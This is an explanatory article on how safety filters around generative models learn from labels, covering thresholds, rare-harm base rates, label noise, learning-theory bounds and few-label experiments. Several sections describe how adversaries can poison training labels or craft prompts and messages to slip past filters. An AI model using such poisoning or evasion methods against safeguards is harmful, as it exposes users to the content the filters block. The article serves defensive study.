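# How many labels a safety filter needs, and what wrong labels do to it

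## What does a safety filter do, and what does it learn from labels?

A safety filter is a classifier, a program that sorts items into classes. It scores content for harm and blocks anything that scores above a set threshold. Companies put these filters around generative models, which write text or make images on request, because the models can produce weapons instructions, abusive images or encouragement to self-harm. A written policy defines what counts as harm. The filter learns its working version of that policy from labels, which are examples that people or other models have marked harmful or harmless. Labels cost money and take experts' time, and somebody often has to read the harmful material to make them. That is why people want to know how few labels are enough and how much damage wrong ones cause.

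### Where a filter acts

The earliest place for a filter is the generator's training data. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used a classifier to find medical text in a large web corpus and kept the generator from learning it. Medicine stood in for dangerous knowledge because the models they could train were too small to show dangerous capabilities. The classifier marked either whole documents or single tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads. Their largest filtered models, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored around chance on two medical exam benchmarks and showed no noticeable loss in other subjects. They write that most leading developers use some basic form of data filtering.

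A filter can also act during sampling, while the generator is still making its output. Many image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until a picture remains. *ASCG* (Kil, Park and colleagues, 2026) adds a nudity classifier that scores the half-made image at every step. If the score exceeds a threshold, the method calculates which changes would lower it and pushes the next step in that direction, most strongly in the regions that raised the score. On Ring-A-Bell, a set of prompts written to defeat safeguards, the share of images that a separate model judged safe or only partly nude rose from 21.5% to 83.5%. *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) points out that ordinary safety classifiers classify only finished images. A classifier for half-made images also needs training examples with every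 degree of noise.

The most familiar safety filters check finished output. The filter is often a guard model, a language model trained to judge prompts or responses. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* describes a common arrangement in which an input guard checks the user's prompt before the generator receives it, and an output guard checks the response before the user sees it. The output guard is there partly to catch harmful answers to innocent requests. A blocked request can still get an answer. Anthropic explained in August 2026 that when a classifier flags a request to Claude Fable 5, a less capable model answers instead.

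### From labels to a score, and from a score to a decision

Developers usually build a safety filter from a language model already trained on text. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes how OpenAI replaced the part of a GPT model that predicts the next word with eight small output units, one for each category of harm. The filter in *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) returns 14 scores between 0 and 1. Its training set held 60,361 records labelled by a jury of language models, plus 106,978 for which a larger model supplied probabilities instead of yes-or-no labels.

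Training compares each score s with its label y, where 1 means harmful and 0 harmless, and adjusts the model to shrink a penalty. Ovalle and colleagues use the standard one, binary cross-entropy:

L(s, y) = −y log s − (1 − y) log(1 − s)

The penalty is near zero when the score and label agree, and it grows without limit as the score approaches certainty in the opposite label. If the model cannot tell a group of items apart, it gives them all the same score s. When a share q of them are labelled "harmful", their average penalty is −q log s − (1 − q) log(1 − s). Setting its derivative to zero gives s = q, so if 30 of 100 such items are labelled harmful, the best score for all of them is 0.3. The filter therefore learns to estimate the probability that an item of this kind would be *labelled* harmful, which matches the probability that it *is* harmful only to the extent that the labels are correct.

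To turn a score into a decision, someone has to pick a threshold above which the filter blocks content. Lowering the threshold catches more harm but also blocks more harmless content. Many developers use 0.5 out of habit, which can hurt performance. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test set for Southeast Asian languages and cultures, found that two well-known guard models, ShieldGemma 9B and LlamaGuard-3 8B, had their highest F1 scores with a threshold around 0.1. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of recall (the share of harmful items that the filter catches) and precision (the share of flagged items that are harmful).

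Models with almost the same F1 at the default threshold can still catch very different shares of harmful requests when false positives are limited. Ovalle and colleagues also set each model's threshold so that it flagged at most 5% of safe items. Iris Content Guard then caught 78.6% of harmful requests, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a general-purpose model, caught 46.6%, even though their F1 on requests was almost the same (88.8% and 88.5%). The scores DeepSeek assigns to items bunch near 0 and 1, which leaves little room to set a threshold between real violations and safe items that resemble them.

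### Misses, false alarms and rare harm

Three quantities describe a filter at a given threshold and the content it meets:

- The miss rate, m, is the share of harmful items that the filter lets through. Much of the literature calls it the false negative rate.
- The false alarm rate, f, is the share of harmless items that the filter blocks, also known as the false positive rate.
- The base rate, p, is the share of items that are harmful before any filtering.

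Moving the threshold lowers either m or f and raises the other, and the right setting depends on the product. A missed item can be unacceptable in a clinical tool, while false alarms are the bigger problem in a tool for fiction writers. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it chose to err towards blocking. It said its safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests, and that they fired in under 5% of sessions on average.

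Suppose a generator produces 10,000 outputs, with p = 1%, m = 5% and f = 1%.

| | Blocked | Released | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |
| Total | 194 | 9,806 | 10,000 |

A false alarm rate of 1% is realistic. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that rate for a method at Anthropic in which Claude assesses each conversation right after responding. The method flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. The 5% miss rate in the table is optimistic by comparison.

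The filter in the table decides correctly on 9,896 of 10,000 outputs, an accuracy of 98.96%. A filter that blocks nothing at all scores 99%. The formula makes the reason plain:

accuracy = 1 − pm − (1 − p)f

The miss rate m has little effect on accuracy because it is multiplied by p, the share of outputs that are harmful, which here is 1%. If m rises from 5% to 50%, so that half of all harmful outputs get through, accuracy falls only from 98.96% to 98.51%. Markov and colleagues had the same problem when they audited their labellers. Overall agreement with the auditors could be arbitrarily high because nearly everything was harmless, so they switched to auditing samples rich in suspected harm, category by category.

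Rarity also decides what a block is worth. Of the 194 blocked outputs in the table, 95 are harmful, which makes the precision 49%. In general:

precision = p(1 − m) / [p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f]

Real base rates are often well under 1% for any single kind of harm. In random samples of OpenAI's traffic, Markov and colleagues found that 3.4% of items earned some undesired label, but only 0.03% contained threatening hate. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. In 10,000 messages with this base rate, a detector with the same m and f would find about 5 real cases and raise about 100 false alarms. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones.

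### What counts as a wrong label

Label noise means labels that differ from those the written policy would give if applied correctly. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (Islam, Kristiadi and Milani, 2026) uses y for the correct label and ỹ for the one in the dataset, and classifies noise by what the chance of an error depends on. Every kind can occur when someone marks spam in an inbox.

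If a person accidentally mislabels one message in fifty, regardless of content, the noise is random because every message has the same chance of a wrong label. If the person leaves a lot of spam unmarked because deleting it is quicker, but rarely marks a genuine message as spam, the noise is class-dependent. The error rate differs between the two classes, and the probability of ỹ depends only on y. If the person's bank has changed its address and every message from the new address goes into the spam folder, the noise is systematic. The errors concentrate on one kind of content, and the wrong labels are consistent with each other.

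This last case is one kind of instance-dependent noise, where the probability of ỹ depends on the item x as well as on y. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) gives the example of a blurry X-ray, which is more likely to be mislabeled than a sharp one. These errors cluster on hard cases, but they may fall in either direction.

The distinction matters because the score estimates how often a kind of message is flagged in the labels. If labelers randomly mislabel 2% of messages, the ideal score for a plainly harmless kind rises from 0 to 0.02, still far below any ordinary threshold. But the bank's messages were all marked as spam, so they get a score near 1.

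When harm is rare, even random errors make a much larger share of the "harmful" labels wrong than of the "harmless" ones. If labellers err at random on 1% of the 10,000 outputs in the table, they correctly mark 99 of the 100 harmful outputs, but also mark 99 of the 9,900 harmless ones as harmful. Half of the "harmful" labels are then wrong, even though 99% of all labels are correct.

The policy often doesn't yield a correct label, though everything above assumes that it does. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes failures, where a labeller misreads or botches the task, from ambiguity in the policy and from differences in values. Its example of ambiguity is a ban on "offensive language" that doesn't say whether quoting such language to teach about it is a violation. Two careful labellers can disagree on that without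 either making an error. OpenAI's taxonomy, as Markov and colleagues present it, settles a very similar case by ruling that hateful speech quoted for commentary is not undesired, so a labeller who marks the quotation as hateful is wrong.

Disagreement between labellers is therefore poor evidence of error until one has looked at the policy. The usual measure, Cohen's kappa, at least removes agreement by luck:

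kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The correction for chance agreement is large when harm is rare. Two people who each mark a random 1% of items as harmful will agree on about 98% of all items, but their kappa will be zero. *CoPE* (2025) trained a small model to label content according to whatever policy it receives. The paper reworded its policies until labellers reached an agreement of at least 0.9. The concern was that a model trained on vaguer policies could do well just by picking up general cultural cues about what seems objectionable.

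Better wording has limits because, as Oesterling and colleagues note, clarifying a policy often means choosing between people's values. They add that the usual remedy, a majority vote, hides whether labellers disagreed about values or about what the policy meant. The filter trains on the majority label in both cases. If the dataset instead keeps every vote, and six in ten labellers call a kind of item harmful, the filter's ideal score for those items is 0.6. Whether the filter flags them then depends on the threshold, because the policy left that question open.

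### Labels for training and labels for testing

How many labels a filter needs depends on what they are for. For training, the number of examples needed to reach a given error with a given confidence is called the sample complexity. Developers can search for harmful examples, write them, or have another model do the labelling, and the mix of harmful and harmless examples need not match real traffic.

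Other labels are used to test the filter, and there is less choice about which items to label for this. Estimating m requires harmful items that the filter has not trained on and that resemble those it will be used on. Estimating p, and hence precision, requires a random sample of real traffic or something equivalent. Ovalle and colleagues advise teams to choose thresholds on a labelled sample of their own conversations, because false alarm rates there may differ from those on the benchmark. Random samples contain few harmful messages, however. At a base rate of 0.05%, labelling 10,000 random messages turns up about five harmful ones, and a filter that misses one in five harmful messages would still catch all five about a third of the time.

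## How many labels does learning theory ask for, with and without errors?

In learning theory, training is a search through a set H of candidate rules, each of which classifies every possible item as harmful or harmless. The learner uses labels to discard bad rules. The usual target, which Leslie Valiant set out in 1984, is a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) rule, meaning that with probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen rule misclassifies at most a fraction ε of new items. The learner gets n labelled items, drawn at random from the same source as the items the filter will judge later. The guarantee has to hold for any source and for whichever rule in H is correct, so the resulting label counts are for the worst case.

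### Correct labels and a perfect rule

Suppose that every label is correct and that one rule in H never errs. The learner can then keep any rule that agrees with all n labels. A rule with an error rate above ε agrees with one random label with probability below 1 − ε, so it survives all n labels with probability below (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn). If H contains |H| rules, the chance that any bad one survives is below |H|e^(−εn). Setting this equal to δ and solving for n gives

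n = (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ))

Take a filter that checks messages for 20 features, such as a price or the name of a drug, and blocks any message with a feature on its blocklist. There are 2²⁰ possible blocklists, about a million. With ε and δ both at 5%, about 337 labels are enough to pick a good one. A 21st feature doubles the number of rules but adds only 14 labels, because n depends on the logarithm of |H|. Greater accuracy requires many more labels. With 20 features, cutting ε from 5% to 1% increases the number fivefold, to about 1,690.

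Most filters have adjustable weights and so choose among infinitely many rules. This makes ln|H| infinite, so the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension d is used instead. It is the size of the largest set of items that the rules in H can split into blocked and released in every possible way. A cut-off on a single score has d = 1, because it can block or release any one item but can't block the lower-scoring of two items while releasing the higher one. A linear rule, which blocks an item if a weighted sum of its inputs is high enough, has d equal to the number of inputs plus one. When d is large, labels on some items may give no information about others.

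Hanneke (2015), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning*, settled how the need grows with d. It is of the order of

(1/ε)(d + ln(1/δ))

Earlier work had shown that any rule consistent with all the labels needs at most about ln(1/ε) times this many labels. Hanneke removed that factor by taking a majority vote among rules trained on overlapping parts of the data. The formula still leaves out a constant factor, which matters to anyone with a labelling budget. The proven minimum that Hanneke cites is only (d − 1)/(32ε), for ε up to 1/8 and δ up to 1/100. The formula is much better for predicting how the number of labels needed changes with d or ε than for predicting the number itself.

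### Random errors

Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, studied random noise in which each label is wrong with probability η, below one half. Usually no rule agrees with all the labels any more, so the learner picks the rule with the fewest disagreements. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, gives the short calculation that makes this work. A rule with true error R disagrees with a label in two cases. Either the label is right and the rule wrong, with probability (1 − η)R, or the label is wrong and the rule right, with probability η(1 − R). Together:

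disagreement = η + (1 − 2η)R

Random noise therefore keeps the rules in the same order but narrows the gaps between them. At η = 20%, a perfect rule disagrees with 20% of the labels and a rule with 5% error disagrees with 23%, so the gap shrinks from five percentage points to three. Chance fluctuations in a sample of n labels shrink in proportion to 1/√n, so detecting a gap that is 1 − 2η times as wide takes 1/(1 − 2η)² times as many labels.

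| Noise rate η | What remains of a 5-point gap | Growth in labels needed | In place of 500 correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 points | 1.6 times | 780 |
| 20% | 3 points | 2.8 times | 1,390 |
| 40% | 1 point | 25 times | 12,500 |

When 50% of the labels are wrong at random, they are no better than coin flips, and collecting more of them doesn't help. When the error rate is below about 20%, random noise does less harm than most other problems in a dataset.

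Angluin and Laird proved the bound n ≥ 2 ln(2|H|/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2η)²). For the 20-feature filter it gives about 14,000 labels even when η is close to zero, against 337 for correct labels. The jump comes from the method of proof, which estimates every rule's disagreement to within half the gap. Laird later found a bound that grows with 1/ε instead of 1/ε², as Diochnos notes. The noise factor cannot be removed, because *Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms* (2016) gives a minimum of order (d + ln(1/δ)) / (ε(1 − 2η)²) that applies even to learners with quantum data. The same factor appears in the simplest case, placing one cut-off on a line of evenly spread scores, where *On Biased Random Walks, Corrupted Intervals, and Learning Under Adversarial Design* (2020) proves that some multiple of ln²(1/δ) / (ε(1 − 2η)²) labels suffices.

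The learner does not have to know η in advance. If H contains a perfect rule, that rule disagrees with a share η of the labels, so the lowest disagreement rate of any rule in H on a large sample is a good estimate of η. Computing time can be a bigger obstacle. Angluin and Laird showed that finding the rule with the fewest disagreements is NP-hard for rules that require every feature on a list to be present, so no known method is fast in every case. Diochnos adds that a different procedure, which tests features one at a time, learns the same rules quickly.

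### When no rule is perfect

A real policy on harassment is unlikely to match any linear rule exactly. The learner can then only aim for an error rate within ε of the best rule in H, and the number of labels it needs rises from about d/ε to about d/ε². Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning*, describe the higher figure as the classical guarantee and cite a result that some classes of rules need at least about that many labels.

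When one rule is perfect, the learner can eliminate any other rule after a single mistake. When the best rule errs on 20% of items and its rival on 21%, both make many mistakes, and the learner has to detect a one-point difference despite random variation in the sample, which is why ε is squared. Ignoring the hidden constants, moving from d/ε to d/ε² multiplies the number of labels needed by 20 at ε = 5% and by 100 at ε = 1%. Random noise at 40% multiplies it by 25.

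If a clear policy gives every item one definite label, the only randomness in the data is in which items are chosen, even if no rule in H reproduces every label. Ben-David and colleagues show that this can reduce the number of labels needed when any two rules in H differ on at most K items. About K^(1/3)d^(2/3)/ε labels are then enough, ignoring logarithms and the terms in δ. Their learner memorises the labelled items and uses the best-fitting rule for everything else. However, two linear rules for text can differ on a practically unlimited number of messages, and for classes with no limit K, the d/ε² minimum can apply even when every label is consistent.

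### Errors with a pattern

*Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) distinguishes "benign" noise, which affects all examples in the same way, from adversarial noise. Tired or biased labellers make errors that fall somewhere between the two, and some kinds of noise in that range are safe.

Diochnos presents a theorem by Sloan in which an adversary gets the chance to flip each label with probability η and may choose not to. The Angluin and Laird bound still holds. Each time the adversary leaves such a label alone, the perfect rule has one disagreement fewer than under random noise, and a bad rule's disagreements fall by at most one. The theorem covers class-dependent noise and noise that concentrates on hard cases, provided that H contains a perfect rule, η is below one half, and no kind of item gets the wrong label more than a share η of the time.

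When more than half the labels for a kind of item are wrong, the rule that fits them best is wrong too. This happens to the bank whose messages all end up in the spam folder. Collecting more labels in the same way only increases the filter's confidence that the bank's messages are spam.

A small share of wrong labels can limit a filter's accuracy, however large the sample, if they fall on the same kinds of content. In an attack Diochnos analyzes, the attacker picks kinds of content that make up a share ε of the data and flips just over half of their labels, which is little more than ε/2 of all labels. At ε = 5%, wrong labels on about 2.5% of the data are enough to push the filter's error to 5%. The same 2.5% scattered at random would raise the number of labels needed by about 11%. An audit that measures only the overall rate of wrong labels can't distinguish these cases.

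Michael Kearns and Ming Li considered an adversary who can replace an example's content as well as its label. They showed that if the adversary controls at least a share ε/(1 + ε) of the examples, no method can guarantee an error below ε, however large n is.

The proof uses only two rules, which differ only in whether they block a new code word for a drug. Suppose that messages with this word make up a share ε of honest data. The adversary replaces a share η of the examples with messages that contain the word and carry the wrong label. Honest examples of the word then make up (1 − η)ε of the data, and false ones make up η. These shares are equal when η = ε/(1 + ε), which is 4.76% for ε = 5%. Among 10,000 examples, about 476 messages with the word are then labeled harmful and about 476 harmless. The data look the same whichever rule is correct, so the learner can only guess, even with a million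 examples. This adversary needs nearly twice the share that the label-flipper needs because it can't choose which honest examples to overwrite.

Learning also takes many more labels when the adversary's share is just below the limit. If the share stays Δ below the limit, *Sample efficient strategies for learning in the presence of noise* gives a minimum of order ε/Δ² + d/Δ labels. With ε = 5% and Δ at one percentage point, the second term is 100d, compared with 20d for clean labels.

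### What rare harm does to the bounds

All these bounds limit the overall error, which is pm + (1 − p)f, where p is the base rate of harm, m is the filter's miss rate and f is its false alarm rate. Misses barely affect this total when harm is rare. Guaranteeing a miss rate of at most m requires an overall error of at most pm, because all of the errors might be misses.

If p = 1% and m = 5%, then ε = 0.05%, and the 20-feature filter needs about 33,700 random labels instead of the 337 it needs at ε = 5%. If the base rate p is instead 0.05%, as OpenAI estimated for messages with signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, the filter needs about 674,000. If no rule is perfect and the number of labels needed grows with 1/ε², lowering ε from 5% to 0.05% multiplies that number by 10,000.

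Only about 337 of those 33,700 labels fall on harmful items. The rest fall on harmless ones, many more than a reasonable limit on false alarms requires. Sampling the two classes separately takes far fewer labels, and Kearns and Li proved their theorem for a learner with separate sources of positive and negative examples. Repeating the finite-H argument for each class, with δ split evenly between them, gives about 350 harmful examples for a 5% miss rate and 1,760 harmless ones for a 1% false alarm rate, or about 2,100 labels in total.

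The guarantee holds only if the harmful examples are a random sample of the harm that will reach the filter. If 1% of items are harmful (p = 1%), someone would have to inspect about 35,000 random items to find 350 harmful ones. Keyword searches are faster, but the guarantee then covers only the kinds of harm that the keywords find.

Zhang, Tian and Li (2026), in *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood*, also reject overall error as the objective when one mistake is far more serious than another, such as classifying a malignant tumour as benign. They cap the error rate for the class where mistakes are most serious and minimise the other errors within that limit. Noisy labels make this difficult, because a miss rate calculated from them can differ from the true one. It would help to know how often each class is mislabelled, but they show that different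 noise rates, combined with different content, can produce exactly the same data. Telling these noise rates apart requires a further assumption about the content.

The difference between scattered and concentrated errors is also larger when harmful items are rare. Random errors on 1% of labels can make half of the "harmful" labels wrong, but the factor 1/(1 − 2η)² is only 1.04, so 4% more labels make up for them. By contrast, suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 labelled items are harmful, and that 50 of those involve one particular kind of harm. If labellers mark 26 of the 50 as harmless, a filter that follows the majority will miss that kind completely. Errors in 0.026% of the labels then make the filter miss at least 5% of harmful items.

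### Why a few hundred labels can work anyway

A common safety filter that needs little compute applies a linear rule to an embedding, the list of numbers a pretrained model uses to represent a text. If the embedding has 768 numbers, d is 769. At ε = 5%, d/ε is about 15,400 labels, but practitioners often get useful filters of this kind from a few hundred.

The unknown constant explains part of the discrepancy. The proven minimum, (d − 1)/(32ε), works out at 24/ε, or 480 labels at ε = 5% and 2,400 at ε = 1%, so a few hundred labels is not far below the minimum for a modest target like 5%. The minimum also means only that any learner with fewer labels fails on some arrangement of content, and embeddings of real text are far from the worst arrangement.

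A pretrained model needs fewer labels because it has already learned from large amounts of unlabelled text which passages resemble each other. A threat and its paraphrase tend to have similar embeddings, so a label on one also gives information about the other. In the first formula, this shrinks the set of rules worth considering. If pretraining left only 1,000 plausible rules, 198 labels would be enough at ε = δ = 5%.

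Pretraining can also leave a wide gap between harmful and harmless items. The margin γ is the distance from the boundary to the nearest item, with every embedding scaled to length 1. If the margin is wide, the boundary can tilt a good deal without changing any decision, so the learner doesn't need to locate it precisely. Diakonikolas, Diakonikolas and Kane (2023), in *Information-Computation Tradeoffs for Learning Margin Halfspaces with Random Classification Noise*, put the number of labels needed under random noise at about 1/(γ²ε), up to logarithmic factors, regardless of how many dimensions the embedding has. With γ = 0.2 and ε = 5%, the expression equals 500.

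That number assumes unlimited computing time. The simple, fast algorithm in the same paper needs about 1/(γ²ε²) labels, which is 10,000 for the same γ and ε. Diakonikolas and colleagues also give evidence that, when labels are noisy, the number of labels any efficient algorithm needs grows at least as fast as 1/ε². They prove this for two broad families of methods.

The third reason is low intrinsic dimension, which means that the data vary in far fewer directions than the embedding has dimensions. If all the embeddings lay in a flat 20-dimensional slice of the 768-dimensional space, a linear rule would have d = 21 on them, and d/ε would be 420 at ε = 5%. Finding such a slice takes only unlabelled text, but real embeddings at best lie close to a slice, not exactly in it.

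Each of these explanations could account for the gap alone, at least with the convenient values used here, so the success of small labelled sets is weak evidence for any one of them. Whether they hold also depends on the content, since a filter can have a wide margin on everyday messages and none on a prompt written to get past it. The few hundred labels give an overall error of about 5%, but because harmful items are rare, a filter with that error could still miss all of them.

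### When the generator can ask

A generator can also use labels directly, by proposing outputs and having each one labelled acceptable or not. Hanneke, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Actively Avoiding Nonsense in Generative Models*, analysed this for nonsense, but the mathematics would apply equally to harm because it uses only yes-or-no answers. The learner gets random examples of real content, all of them valid, and can query an oracle to check whether any given output is invalid. Given a class Q of candidate generators, the learner must cover real content almost as well as the best generator in Q that never produces anything invalid, and at most a share ε₂ of its own outputs may be invalid.

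If the resulting generator has to be a member of Q, the number of questions needed can grow exponentially. In the proof, an output consists of k features, each on or off. A generator in Q picks a set of features and switches each of them on or off at random. An output is valid if fewer than k/6 features are on, or if all the features that are on belong to a hidden set of size k/3. The best valid generator uses exactly that hidden set. Real examples have only one feature on, so they give no clue to the hidden set. Questions about outputs with fewer than k/6 features on don't help either, because the answer is always "valid", and with more than k/3 on it is always "invalid". A question about an output between those limits eliminates at most one of e^(k/216) possible hidden sets. That is about 11 billion sets for k = 5,000 but only about ten for k = 500, so the proof gives only a weak bound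 for small problems.

The difficulty disappears if the result may lie outside Q. Hanneke and colleagues start with the generator in Q that best fits the real examples, draw outputs from it and ask whether each is valid. If any are invalid, they refit, excluding every generator that could produce a known invalid output, and repeat. If every round produces an invalid output, they pick one of the earlier generators at random and filter its outputs. The filter releases an output only if at least one generator from a later round could also have produced it. Otherwise it returns an item known to be valid.

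The check works because the later generators avoid all the invalid outputs found so far. If an earlier generator and a later one could both produce a substantial amount of invalid content, the questions would probably have turned some of it up, and the refit would have excluded the later generator. The number of questions is of the order of

M² ln|Q| / (ε₁²ε₂)

where ε₁ is the permitted loss of coverage and M the largest possible loss on one item. With M = 1, a million candidate generators and both tolerances at 5%, this is about 110,000 before constants. That is polynomial, and still hundreds of times the size of a small labelled set.

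The theorem assumes an oracle that never errs, so its guarantee doesn't cover wrong labels. It also assumes that a generator either can or can't produce a given text. Language models give almost every text some small probability, so the check would let nearly everything through unless the designer treated very unlikely texts as impossible.

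## How few human labels have been enough in practice?

Most experiments with very small labelled sets start from a model that others have already trained on large amounts of data, so the labels only have to teach it one new distinction. Yoon, Myoung and colleagues (2023), in *Censored Sampling of Diffusion Models Using 3 Minutes of Human Feedback*, took this approach with image generators that could already make good images but sometimes made unwanted ones.

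### Steering an image generator

They trained a small classifier, which they call a reward model, to estimate r(x), the probability that an image x is acceptable. The aim is to draw images from a new distribution:

p_censored(x) ∝ p(x) · r(x)

Here p(x) describes what the original generator makes. Images with r near 0 almost disappear, and the rest keep their relative frequencies. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, log p(x) + log r(x). A diffusion model already moves the half-made image towards higher log p at every step, so the method only has to add a push towards higher log r, without changing the generator.

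When bad images are rare, a random sample contains far more good ones. Yoon and colleagues therefore trained five reward models on the same few bad images, each with a different random draw of equally many good ones, and multiplied the five scores. If four scores are 0.95 and the fifth is 0.1, the product is 0.08, so an image effectively needs a high score from all five models. The fifth model then provides most of the push, because with the usual logistic output each model's push is proportional to 1 − r, where r is its score. That is 0.9 for the fifth model and 0.05 for each of the others.

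The first target was the "crossed 7", a handwritten seven with a bar through its stem, in the output of a generator trained only on sevens. Labelling about 100 images took less than two minutes and turned up the ten crossed sevens used for training. The best version of the method, which also repeats and strengthens the push, gave these results:

| Unwanted feature | Bad examples used | Labelling time | Share before | Share after |
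|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossed 7s | 10 | under 2 minutes | 11.9% | 0.42% |
| Watermarks on churches | 30 | about 3 minutes | 11.4% | 0.76% |
| Human faces in photos of a fish | 30 | up to 3 minutes | 68.6% | 1.0% |
| Text in pictures of a person | 100 | up to 5 minutes | 23.7% | 1.24% |
| Visibly broken bedrooms | 100 | about 15 minutes | 12.6% | 1.36% |

The last two tasks took about 600 and 900 labels. For the fish photos, Yoon and colleagues labelled ten bad and ten good images in each of three rounds, taking the images for the second and third rounds from the already steered generator. With this method, 2.2% of generated images had faces before the final refinements, compared with 6.8% when all 60 labelled images came from the original generator.

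More labels did not always help. A single reward model trained on 30 bad and 30 good images left 3.02% of images watermarked, while one trained on the same 30 bad images and about 150 good ones left 3.84%. The smaller, balanced set also did better on embedded text, but the larger set did better on sevens (0.98% against 1.30%) and slightly better on bedrooms. The ensemble did better than either single model on all four tasks. It left 1.36% of images watermarked before the refinements, so the extra good images were useful once they were split into balanced sets.

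### Text filters from 5 to 80 examples

Custom text filters used to need thousands of labels or more. In *Towards Agile Text Classifiers for Everyone*, Mozes, Hoffmann and colleagues (2023) reduced that number with prompt-tuning, which leaves a language model unchanged and places a few learned vectors in front of each input. Training adjusted only 81,920 numbers for PaLM, a Google model with 62 billion parameters. Three of their tests used ParlAI, a collection of offensive and harmless dialogue. For its adversarial part, crowdworkers wrote offensive messages that an existing classifier judged safe. The table gives F1 scores and includes the much smaller BERT model, the earlier standard, for comparison.

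| Model and number of training examples | Standard messages | Adversarial messages | Longer dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, 24,000 | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| T5 XXL, 80 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| T5 XXL, 2,000 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.48 |
| PaLM, 80 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| PaLM, 2,000 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.81 |

With 80 examples, PaLM roughly matched BERT on standard messages and beat it on the other two tests. T5 XXL, which has 11 billion parameters, was useless with 80. Mozes and colleagues also used 500 labelled validation examples, not counted in the 80, to decide which stage of training to keep. On standard messages, PaLM didn't need tuning and scored 0.89 with at most 12 examples in its prompt.

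Google's developer guide applies a similar method to a small model from its Gemma family. With 200 examples of hate speech and harmless comments, the filter reaches an F1 of 0.80, and with 800 it reaches 0.84. Its AUC, the chance that a random harmful item scores higher than a random harmless one, rises from 0.78 to 0.88.

Teams often need to add a rule to a working filter after seeing only a handful of violations. Balashankar, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Few-shot Generalization of Safety Classifiers via Data Augmented Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, simulated this by training PaLM on four kinds of toxic comment and giving it five random examples of a fifth. Without the five examples, the AUC on the new kind was between 0.69 and 0.78. Prompt-tuning on the five alone raised it to between 0.74 and 0.82. Adding 100 examples of the old kinds that resembled the five new ones gave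 the best results, with an AUC of about 0.9. For threats, the AUC rose from 0.71 without the five examples to 0.91 with this method.

In a second task, judging how morally acceptable an action is on a five-point scale, the same method raised F1 from 17–31% to 36–38%. This is a large gain, but the classifier is still poor. A hundred randomly chosen old examples barely helped, so the old examples had to resemble the new ones to help much. The figure of five labels therefore applies to adding a rule when a team already has plenty of labels for related rules.

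A third approach is to train a classifier on the numbers a language model computes internally as it processes a text. In *Lightweight Safety Classification Using Pruned Language Models*, Sawtell, Masterman and colleagues (2024) trained a linear classifier with 897 parameters on the numbers from a middle layer of Qwen 2.5 0.5B, a general model small enough for a laptop. With five labelled examples, the classifier scored an F1 of 0.82 on 1,700 test items, while two versions of the guard model Llama Guard 3 scored 0.65 and 0.71. With 15 examples it scored 0.87, above GPT-4o's 0.82. With more examples it peaked at 0.95.

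### Unlabelled text, local text and libraries of cases

Work from 2025 and 2026 gives a better idea of how much additional labels help. In *Semi-Supervised Learning for Large Language Models Safety and Content Moderation*, Dinută, Sîrbu and Rebedea (2025) used prompts from the WildGuardMix dataset to train DeBERTa, a language model with about 180 million parameters, to recognise harmful prompts. They then added semi-supervised training, which also uses unlabelled text. The model guesses a label for an unlabelled prompt and, if it is confident enough, is trained to give the same label to a reworded version. Other language models reworded the prompts, with instructions to preserve any malicious intent.

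| Labelled prompts | F1, labels only | F1, best method with unlabelled text |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.748 | 0.795 |
| 2,000 | 0.828 | 0.856 |
| 77,013 | 0.870 | – |

Increasing the number of labels from 200 to 2,000 raised the score by eight points, and the next 75,000 labels raised it by only four. Adding unlabelled text brought the score with 2,000 labels to within 1.4 points of the score with the full dataset. Judging responses was harder, with an F1 of 0.586 using 200 labels and 0.721 using all 34,038.

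LionGuard 2, a filter that the Singapore government uses, relied on human labels to choose the models that would label its training data. In *LionGuard 2*, Tan, Chua and colleagues (2025) had six people and six language models label the same material, and kept the three models that agreed best with the people. Those three labelled the whole dataset, and the team discarded texts on which the models disagreed. The 26,207 texts left for training came mostly from Singaporean forums. The filter is a small network on top of frozen embeddings from OpenAI, and retraining it takes under two minutes.

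LionGuard 2 scored an F1 of 88.1% on a public test in Singlish, Singapore's mixture of English, Chinese, Malay and Tamil. The best of the other moderation systems scored 69.6%. Training on local comments alone gave an average F1 of 80.3%, and training on public English datasets alone gave 45.3%. Keeping the same labels but switching to the next-best embedding lowered the Singlish score to 64.2%. The filter was much weaker in Tamil, at 66.6%, and adding machine-translated Tamil examples made it worse.

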